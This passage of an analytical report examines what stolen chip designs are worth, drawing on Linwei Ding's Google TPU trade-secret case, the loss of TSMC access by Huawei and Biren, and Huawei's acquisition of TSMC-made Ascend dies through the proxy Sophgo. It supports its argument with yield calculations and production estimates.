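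In early December, Google's security staff questioned Ding about a later batch of uploads and closed the matter after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. They reopened it at the end of the month, after someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

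### Could the files have rebuilt Google's supercomputer?

Prosecutor Molly Priedeman, relying on the government's expert witnesses, told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). The defense's expert, Steve Novak, had read the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because good specifications can save a team years of choosing between designs and still leave it unable to build any of them.

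The chip files Ding took were almost certainly architecture documents. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) refers to stolen "chip blueprints", which suggests something a factory could print, but the indictment lists specifications, instruction sets and design documents, and mentions neither RTL nor layout files. A PDF of notes also cannot hold the layout of a large accelerator in any usable form, since the layout can fill hundreds of gigabytes. RTL is text, so Ding could have pasted some of it into a note, but at 50 lines a page, 2,425 pages would hold about 120,000 lines, and the code for a modern accelerator runs to millions.

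To make a TPU from them, he would have needed engineers to write and check the RTL, as well as EDA software, substitutes for the circuits that Broadcom supplies to Google, a foundry's design kit, HBM and advanced packaging. The Wire China's account of his business plans mentions no foundry. By 2023 US controls had barred TSMC from making the most powerful Chinese AI chips, and Chinese companies with good designs of their own were already struggling to get their chips made.

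Plan C avoided this problem by relying on chips that Nvidia had designed and TSMC had made. But Nvidia had needed a license since August 2022 to sell the A100 or H100 to China, and the chips were expensive. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would have cost $300 million, while the $8 million that Ding and Yuan hoped to raise would have bought fewer than 270. Zhisuan's later plan, to sell cluster software to organizations that already had chips, needed much less capital.

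That software is the part of the stolen material that could have been useful with other chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split the work among thousands, which must exchange results constantly. One slow link or broken chip can stall the rest. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. Software that quickly finds the fault and restarts the work gets more out of the same hardware. As a hypothetical example, if better software raised the share of a cluster's capacity spent on useful arithmetic from 30% to 40%, the owner would gain as much as by buying a third more chips.

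Fast networking may have been especially valuable in China. Until October 2023, Nvidia could sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between chips. Engineers could recover some of the lost speed by managing the traffic between chips better, which Google had long done at large scale.

Some evidence also suggests that the files would have been hard to use. In 2022, before Ding found a job in China, a company that had interviewed him said through his recruiter that Google's infrastructure was mostly self-developed and highly integrated, so someone from Google might not adapt well elsewhere. Documents about that infrastructure would be hard to apply elsewhere for the same reason. A method for recovering from a failed TPU may work on a cluster of GPUs, but the code around it and the parts that depend on Google's own network card would need rewriting.

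China also had engineers who could build such systems. In February 2024, a month after the FBI searched Ding's home, engineers from Peking University and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published a paper called *MegaScale*. *MegaScale* describes how they trained a model on 12,288 GPUs and dealt with slow and failing machines. ByteDance would have gained little from Ding's files, and other Chinese companies could now read its methods for free. The files would have been more useful to the organizations Zhisuan was courting, such as a regional computing center that had several thousand GPUs but no one who knew how to run them together.

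Such customers might have gained nearly as much from Ding himself. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to brief Rongshu's staff on Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. At trial his lawyers described the notes as a way of retaining what he had learned. If so, the files were useful only for what he could not remember, which would include much of the exact specifications but far less of the general design of a system he had worked on for years.

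Novak's view that the files could not reproduce even part of the system therefore seems too strong, at least for the GPU software. But Ding's claim that Zhisuan could replicate Google's platform was a sales pitch, and the files would not have been enough to do so.

### Conviction, partial acquittal and sanctions

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took about three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires intent or knowledge that the crime will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

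Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google's patents already disclosed part of the contents. The jury rejected this argument, but such broad access should worry any company that keeps design documents on a shared internal site, because a mid-level engineer needed no special access to collect much of this material.

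The espionage counts proved weaker. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria let them go ahead but called one of the government's theories "dubious", Courthouse News reported. Under that theory, Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity the state was offering. At a hearing in June, Chhabria pressed prosecutors on the dates. The charged thefts ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's plans to work with state bodies came from that autumn. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when those plans were well advanced, but prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

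On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he threw out the seven espionage counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

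Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the same restitution but a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored.

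On October 19, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law aimed at foreign companies that take part in or benefit from significant thefts of US trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies them as Zhisuan and four investment and management entities that belong to MiraclePlus or have links to it. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury listing for one of the funds. The listing blocks the fund's US property, prohibits all transactions with it except imports of goods, and restricts lending by US banks.

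China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, a tiny company whose founder was convicted of theft. An investor that wants to deal with American banks or partners now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, even if it never becomes a product.

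### What anyone was willing to pay

None of the three cases is known to have involved a sale of chip design files, but they did involve several sums of money that people could easily mistake for prices.

| Case | Sum | What it was for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $100 million | The thief's own valuation of the files | No known buyer |
| Nvidia | $1 million | A way around the mining limiter | No known sale |
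| Ding | About $14,800 a month | Salary as Rongshu's technology chief | Job accepted |
| Ding | $5–8 million | First funding round for a cluster business | Three investors declined |
| Ding | $300,000 | MiraclePlus's standard payment for 7% of a startup | Investment agreement signed |
| Ding | Nearly $190,000 | Restitution | Ordered by the court |

MiraclePlus's terms imply that all of Zhisuan was worth about $4.3 million, including Ding's experience and whatever he had taken. But MiraclePlus offers every startup in its program the same deal, so the files had no visible effect on the price. Restitution doesn't measure the files' market value either, because it compensates a victim for losses, and Google could still use its documents.

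The value of the files also mattered to the sentence, because US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms when a thief causes or intends a larger financial loss. The defense argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended any financial harm. It asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). It also cited Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. Chhabria's sentence was harsher than the defense wanted but far below the ten-year maximum for each theft count.

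At the start of Ding's trial, the defense compared the documents to one piece of a puzzle. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported the defense's argument that the value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. Prosecutors pointed instead to the decade of work behind the designs. Both arguments concern Google's investment rather than how useful the files could be to Ding.

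When investors turned Ding down in April 2023, he had already made nearly all of his uploads. They did not know about the stolen files, but their reasons are relevant to what the files were worth. Sinovation said it saw demand for the product, but that many technical points were missing and it needed more detail on the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible.

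## Huawei and Biren: good designs without a leading foundry

Huawei and Biren, two Chinese companies, help show what a complete chip design is worth to someone without a leading foundry. Both lawfully owned advanced designs and employed the engineers who had written them, but lost access to TSMC. The thefts from AMD, Nvidia and Google are weaker evidence because none of the files taken is known to have reached a factory.

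### Huawei's three years without a flagship chip

TSMC used to make both Huawei's Kirin phone chips and its Ascend accelerators. In May 2020, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs with US equipment or software, which nearly every advanced factory uses. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Five weeks later, Huawei launched a phone with the Kirin 9000, made on TSMC's 5nm process. Huawei had one of the most advanced phone chip designs in the world, but its supply was limited to the chips TSMC had already delivered.

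As the stock ran down, Huawei turned to its American competitor Qualcomm, which had a US license to sell it phone chips without 5G. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimates that 190 million Huawei phone chips a year disappeared from the market. Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek gained most of those sales. Huawei lost them even though it still had all its design files.

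In August 2023 Huawei returned with the Kirin 9000S, which the Chinese foundry SMIC made on a 7nm process. Huawei had also redesigned much of the chip, including its main processor cores. The fastest core ran at 2.62 gigahertz, compared with 3.13 in the 5nm Kirin 9000. Patel and his colleagues judged the new chip comparable to Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old. They also compared a small core, licensed from the British firm Arm, in the Kirin and in a Qualcomm chip made on Samsung's 4nm process. The two versions had about the same performance per watt, so using an older node can reduce performance less than the node's name suggests.

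Huawei's engineers had a finished 5nm design throughout those three years. They needed some of that time to adapt their work, but they could not sell a new flagship chip until SMIC could make one in volume.

### How engineers move a design to an older node

The designer first has to persuade the new foundry to accept it as a customer, because it needs the foundry's process design kit. Engineers then replace every circuit library built for the old process: the standard cells, the on-chip memory, and the partly analog circuits that connect the chip to HBM and other chips. If nobody sells a needed block for the new process, the engineers have to design it.

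Next, EDA software converts the RTL into a netlist of the new cells. These cells are slower, so some signals no longer arrive within one tick of the chip's clock. Engineers can slow the clock or divide the work into more steps. Adding steps changes the RTL, so they have to repeat part of the verification. They then lay out the chip again, with larger blocks and longer wires between them, which add more delay. The new layout has to pass checks for timing, heat, voltage and the foundry's geometric rules before anyone makes masks. Engineers then test the first chips and tune the drivers for the new speeds.

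TSMC's published comparison of its 5nm and 7nm processes gives an idea of how much performance a chip loses on the older process. The 5nm process packs logic 1.8 times as densely, on-chip memory 1.35 times and analog circuits about 1.2 times. Its chips also run 15% faster at the same power, or use 30% less power at the same speed. A chip moved from 5nm to 7nm would therefore run about 13% slower at the same power, or need about 43% more power to keep its speed.

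A hypothetical 500 mm² accelerator designed for 5nm might have 300 mm² of logic, 150 mm² of memory and 50 mm² of analog circuits. At 7nm these would take up about 540, 200 and 60 mm², or 800 mm² in total, which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. Nvidia's H100, at 814 mm², would grow to about 1,300 mm² if it had the same mix of circuits, so engineers would have to redesign it by cutting features or dividing it into two dies.

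Intel chose to make a similar move in 2021, when it adapted a processor core designed for its 10nm process to its older 14nm process. The resulting desktop chip had eight cores, down from ten in its predecessor, but its die was about a third larger, even though Intel knew the design and both factories as well as anyone could.

Companies rarely publish the cost of such a move. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2018 that designing a chip cost about $298 million at 7nm and $542 million at 5nm. Those totals include architecture and software, much of which a company could reuse, so moving an existing design to 7nm should cost well under $298 million, even with a new set of masks.

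The move would probably take at least a year. Even OpenAI's fast project took nine months to reach tape-out, and processing the wafers adds several more. Qualcomm announced a TSMC version of its flagship phone chip in 2022 only about six months after the Samsung version, but its engineers must have started well before the Samsung version went on sale. Both factories were making 4nm-class chips, so Qualcomm didn't have to fit the design onto an older node. Qualcomm advertised the TSMC version as about 10% faster, with up to 30% lower power use, though the design was largely the same.

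### Why large dies suffer most from defects

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and fewer large dies fit on a wafer. A simple formula estimates the share that work:

**Y = e^(−A·D)**

Y is the yield, A is the die's area in square centimeters, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die.

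A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm² (8 cm²) each. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−0.8), or 45%, so about 29 dies work. At 0.3 defects per cm², the yield falls to e^(−2.4), or 9%, and about 6 work. Tripling the defect rate cuts output by about four-fifths. These two defect rates are illustrative, and the table compares them with published estimates.

| Defects per cm² | Basis | Yield at 800 mm² | Working dies out of 64 |
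|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes in 2023, from Patel and colleagues | 57% | 37 |
| 0.10 | Illustration | 45% | 29 |
| 0.14 | SMIC's 7nm process in 2023, from Patel and colleagues | 33% | 21 |
| 0.26 | Implied by an Epoch AI example | 12% | 8 |
| 0.30 | Illustration | 9% | 6 |

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the SMIC figure of 0.14 is hearsay from sources in China. The 0.26 comes from a hypothetical Epoch AI calculation that assumes 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work and applies the same defect rate to a large accelerator. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on Huawei's best accelerators had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Under the formula, those yields correspond to roughly 0.14 and 0.24 defects per cm² for dies of about 665 mm². The public estimates therefore agree fairly well, though none comes from SMIC.

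The formula also leaves out two practical factors. Switching off a die's faulty units raises the share of usable dies. Some dies with no fatal defect run too slowly or use too much power, which lowers that share.

Moving a design to an older factory makes each die larger and raises the defect rate. A wafer would fit about 111 dies of the hypothetical 500 mm² accelerator, and about 67 of them would work at 0.1 defects per cm². At the same defect rate, a wafer of the larger 7nm dies would yield 29 that work. At 0.3 defects per cm², only 6 would work, and each would be slower than the original or use more power. The owner would still have all its design files but would get over 90% fewer working dies from each wafer.

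Huawei responded by making its dies smaller. Its best accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer of the larger dies would supply about 7 accelerators, and a wafer of the smaller ones about 25. Each of the smaller accelerators has only 60% as much logic, but the wafer still provides about twice as much working silicon. Design changes can therefore make up for part of a weaker factory's lower yield, though each chip is less powerful.

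### The Ascend accelerators in 2026

TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019 on a 7nm process. SMIC later took over, but a teardown of the 910C still found TSMC logic dies, which Huawei had obtained through intermediaries. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production, a 7nm-class process called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin GPUs.

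Huawei makes two versions of the 950. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has slower memory and suits the stage of inference that processes the prompt. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and is meant for generating answers and for training. Both use the same logic dies, which perform about 1 petaflop (a million billion operations a second) of 8-bit arithmetic, roughly half as much as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950.

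By one measure, Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI's production totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI rates the 950 on 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C does not natively support, and the 910C on 16-bit. Still, the drop is consistent with Huawei having shrunk the chip to suit the factory that makes it.

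| | Huawei Ascend | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, though about a quarter in number of chips. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei more than the shortage of logic dies does. Epoch AI also estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators are 950PRs, which use other memory.

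Demand is well ahead of supply. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a single data center, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. It also claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Any such lead is due in large part to the controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out.

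Huawei's design work is running ahead of schedule. In 2025, it told Caixin Global (2025) and others to expect the Ascend 960 in late 2027. In September 2026, it moved the training version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) adds that a second version will follow in the third quarter and that each should be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. At the same event, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Huawei therefore needs more production far more urgently than it needs more designs.

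The 960 will use the same SMIC process as the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. Huawei is also connecting more chips together, with up to 8,192 accelerators on its new system's fastest network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that scale, so performance depends heavily on how well the software assigns work to the chips. Larger systems also need more power, more switches and more optical parts that can fail.

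Stacking two layers of logic, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, could eventually make up for some of the missing density. For its 2026 phone chip, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimeter and 41% lower power. But a stack works only if both dies work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, compared with only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

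### Biren's BR100

Biren started much smaller than Huawei. Zhang Wen, a former president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, co-founded it in Shanghai in 2019. In August 2022 it unveiled its BR100 accelerator, which TSMC made on a 7nm process. The chip had 77 billion transistors and two logic dies totaling 1,074 mm². Biren said it could perform about 1 petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the same as the H100, which Nvidia had designed for a more advanced process.

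Biren needed about a third more silicon than Nvidia to do this, and the BR100 had only about half the H100's memory bandwidth. An independent comparison might also have shown weaker results for the BR100 than Biren's own did. Even so, a three-year-old startup had designed a 7nm chip that could compete with Nvidia's best on some tasks, as long as TSMC made it.

On October 7, 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Biren concluded that its products fell outside the limits and that it could keep using TSMC, according to The Star's *Chinese chip startup shows key gap in Biden export curbs* (2022). But TSMC reportedly halted shipments to Biren, which was said to be planning to lay off a third of its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S.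 Sanctions*. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* says the rules did not explain whether a disabled part of a chip counted toward the limits. TSMC could lose much more by misreading the rules than it could earn from one startup.

Nvidia faced the same rules but kept access to its foundry, and it soon adapted its best chips into the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China. US officials had expected this redesign to take years, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's sales to China over the following year exceeded $9 billion, including some chips for other uses. Biren's 2023 revenue was 62 million yuan (about $9 million).

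In October 2023 the US closed the A800 loophole and added Biren to its Entity List, a list of organizations that suppliers need a license to deal with. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* reports that this prevented Biren from using TSMC. Biren also recorded a special loss of 108.7 million yuan on certain assets that year, which Tom's Hardware links to its addition to the Entity List.

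| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 1,018 |
| 2023 | 62 | 886 |
| 2024 | 337 | 827 |
| First half of 2025 | 59 | 572 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,236 | 804 |

From 2022 to 2024, Biren spent nearly seven times as much on research and development as it earned in revenue. It sold accelerators based on the BR106 chip and later the BR166, which joins two BR106 dies in one package. It expected to capture only about 0.2% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The US Entity List restrictions allowed Biren to keep using anything it had received before October 2023, so some early sales may have included chips made by TSMC. Since then, Biren has relied more on Chinese suppliers.

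Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 21 times that of a year earlier, and 凤凰网's *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026) reports a loss of 377 million yuan, down from 1.6 billion. The more plausible explanation is that Biren found more production capacity just as Chinese customers had fewer Nvidia chips to buy. A sudden improvement in its designs is unlikely to explain the growth, since its design team had been working all along.

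Biren's share offering valued the company at about HK$46 billion ($5.9 billion), and the share price jumped 76% on the first day of trading in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). As in Nvidia's Groq deal, the buyers paid for much more than design files. Biren's investors also got a share in a market that the US had partly closed to Nvidia.

### Would a thief do better or worse?

Huawei and Biren also knew their designs thoroughly. They had the complete tests and could ask the engineers who wrote a circuit why they built it that way. A thief with the same files would take longer to adapt them to the same foundry and would make more mistakes. A stolen copy of either company's design would therefore probably do no better at that foundry than the original did.

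The Huawei and Biren cases don't set an upper bound on how much a thief could gain from stolen chip designs. Huawei already had good designs, so another one would have helped it only a little. A country with a 7nm factory but weak chip designers might gain much more from the same design. A thief could also steal a better design than Huawei's and copy the architecture without reproducing the layout.

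A comparison with Nvidia's H100 gives a rough estimate of that gain. The H100's logic die covers 814 mm², almost exactly the combined area of the Ascend 950's two dies, but it performs twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. If the whole difference came from Nvidia's design, copying it perfectly could double the 950's performance. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the difference must come from TSMC's faster and more efficient transistors.

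Even so, stolen designs could be very valuable to a thief that makes as many chips as Huawei. If they doubled the performance of every Ascend made in 2026, they would add computing power equal to 880,000 H100s, though Huawei's total would still be only about 8% of Nvidia's. A thief able to make 15,000 accelerators a year would gain one-hundredth as much from the same designs.

A company with a 7nm factory can also get many of Nvidia's ideas without stealing files. Patel and colleagues report that Biren hired many designers from Nvidia's Shanghai office, and they consider its architecture very reminiscent of Nvidia's. They also accuse MetaX, another Chinese GPU company, of copying Nvidia by making its chips compatible with CUDA, the software platform most AI developers use. Huawei added support for CUDA's way of organizing work to the Ascend 950, even though this took up some of the chip's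 reduced area. Stolen files would add details these companies could not learn from former Nvidia employees, public documents or finished chips.

Stolen software may help sooner, because it can improve accelerators that a company has already made. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia machine produced nearly five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another, but both programs are open source, so anyone can study them. A thief could learn more methods from Nvidia's closed software, but would have to rewrite much of the code for other chips because it uses Nvidia's own instructions.

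DeepSeek's experience suggests how hard that work can be. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. They knew the hardware and had all of its software, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

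## How Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC

Huawei obtained between two and three million Ascend logic dies from TSMC's factories after TSMC cut it off in 2020. US and Taiwanese officials say the dies reached Huawei through other companies, the best known of which is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Huawei already owned the design and used deception to gain access to fabrication.

### An order from Sophgo

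Sophgo designs chips for specialized AI tasks such as video analysis. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* links it to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines and whose boss, Micree Zhan, reportedly co-founded Sophgo. Huawei was on a US list of companies that TSMC could not supply. Sophgo was not, so TSMC could accept its orders as long as the chips stayed below the US performance limits. According to the article, a Huawei connection would be surprising because Bitmain depends on TSMC for its own chips and had a lot to lose.

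As an accepted customer, Sophgo could also get TSMC's process design kit, which the layout had to match. Huawei's engineers knew TSMC's 7nm process from working on the first Ascend 910. Nobody has said publicly who drew the final layout, but the two companies together probably had everything TSMC would expect from an ordinary client.

### The teardown and the denials

The Canadian research firm TechInsights exposed the arrangement by buying a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and grinding down its Ascend 910B processor, as heise online's *Surprise* describes. Identifying a chip's manufacturer takes far less work than reconstructing its circuit. On October 22, 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* reported that TSMC had made the processor, and took this as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips itself.

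TSMC said it had notified the Taiwanese and US governments and had shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. It also stopped supplying Sophgo, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

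TSMC's statement could be true, since TSMC may not have known whose chip it was making. Sophgo's is harder to believe because, even if it sold the dies to another company in good faith, it would still have to explain why it ordered a chip that matched Huawei's. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who say Huawei used proxies like Sophgo to get around the sanctions. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

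In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had analyzed the newer 910C, which joins two of these dies in one package. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die as in 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. If so, Huawei was still using its old stock.

The known penalties have fallen mainly on the intermediaries. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025 the US added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List; 14 were in China and two in Singapore. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. Notebookcheck writes that TSMC paid a $1 billion fine, but neither the company nor the US government is known to have announced one.

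### How many dies, and how many accelerators

Government officials gave the lowest of the main estimates, telling CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a figure of 2.9 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also published by SemiAnalysis, using the firm's own production data. The analyst Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The higher figures may rest on some of the same industry sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

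Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived advanced packaging. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Estimate | Dies from TSMC | Source of the figure | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Government officials | 1 million | 750,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | Its own production data | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
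| Heim | About 3 million | An analyst's own estimate | 1.5 million | 1.13 million |

These figures are upper limits, because Huawei put many of the dies into the single-die 910B. SemiAnalysis suggests the stock was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, which leaves none for packaging losses. If 75% of the 910Cs survived packaging, there would be about 790,000 instead of 1.05 million.

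SMIC would have struggled to make 2.9 million good dies. In late 2024 it could process about 20,000 7nm wafers a month, CSIS reports, and each wafer held roughly 80 Ascend dies, of which about 16 worked fully. At that rate, the order would have taken 181,000 wafers, or nine months of SMIC's entire 7nm output, with nothing left for Huawei's phones. Based on its yields for large 7nm-class dies, TSMC probably got 40 to 50 good dies per wafer, so it needed only about 58,000 to 73,000 wafers.

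Estimates of SMIC's own production differ much more. SMIC began to increase production of the 910B die only in the third quarter of 2024. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. In June 2025, a US export-control official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which would need at most 400,000 dies. Patel and colleagues think that number is far too low. Even by their estimate, the dies from TSMC nearly matched two years of SMIC's output, and by the official's they exceeded it several times over.

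TSMC's dies alone could have supplied nearly all the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and forecast for 2025, based on SemiAnalysis's count of those dies. Based on the officials' count, they could have supplied about three-quarters. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, but making them takes roughly 2.6 million because some are lost in packaging.

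### Why memory became the limit

Huawei also had to stockpile HBM. News of US plans to restrict HBM sales to China leaked in August 2024, but the controls did not come until December. CSIS's sources say Huawei used the time to collect at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

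With only TSMC's 2.9 million dies to package, Huawei would have had slightly more memory than it needed. Adding the 2.5 million dies forecast from SMIC for 2025 brings the total to 5.4 million, enough for 2.7 million 910Cs, but Huawei would have enough memory for only 1.6 million. Packaging failures reduce the number further, because a failed 910C can waste eight memory stacks along with its two dies. If 75% survived packaging, Huawei would have about 1.2 million working accelerators.

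In trade talks in 2025, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or to lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. This suggests that the Chinese government also no longer considered logic dies its most urgent shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stockpile of Samsung memory, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could support about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. It expects the stockpiles of foreign dies and memory to run out by the end of the year.

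### What a place in TSMC's queue was worth

Huawei had to pay for these dies. At about $10,000 per 7nm wafer, a common outside estimate, 58,000 to 73,000 wafers would have cost roughly $580 million to $730 million. TSMC lost no secrets and was presumably paid its normal price. The sales harmed the export controls and TSMC's standing with the governments that enforce them.

Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so 750,000 to 1.09 million accelerators equal about 600,000 to 870,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers only about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, which would lower the range to between 450,000 and 650,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 production will equal 880,000 H100s. One deception thus gave Huawei at least half a year's worth of computing power at its 2026 rate of production,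 and perhaps a full year's.

Access to TSMC helped Huawei more in 2024 than a stolen design could have. SMIC was only beginning to produce Ascend dies in quantity, so even a design twice as good would only have doubled the computing power of a small supply. TSMC could make a design Huawei already had, and it got about three times as many good dies from each wafer as SMIC did.

The gain was temporary, because once TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Huawei could not order more dies there. The finished dies also would not have taught SMIC much about manufacturing. Their main lasting benefit was to give SMIC time to install machines and improve its yield while Huawei kept selling accelerators and kept its customers writing software for them.

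### The foundry rule of January 2025

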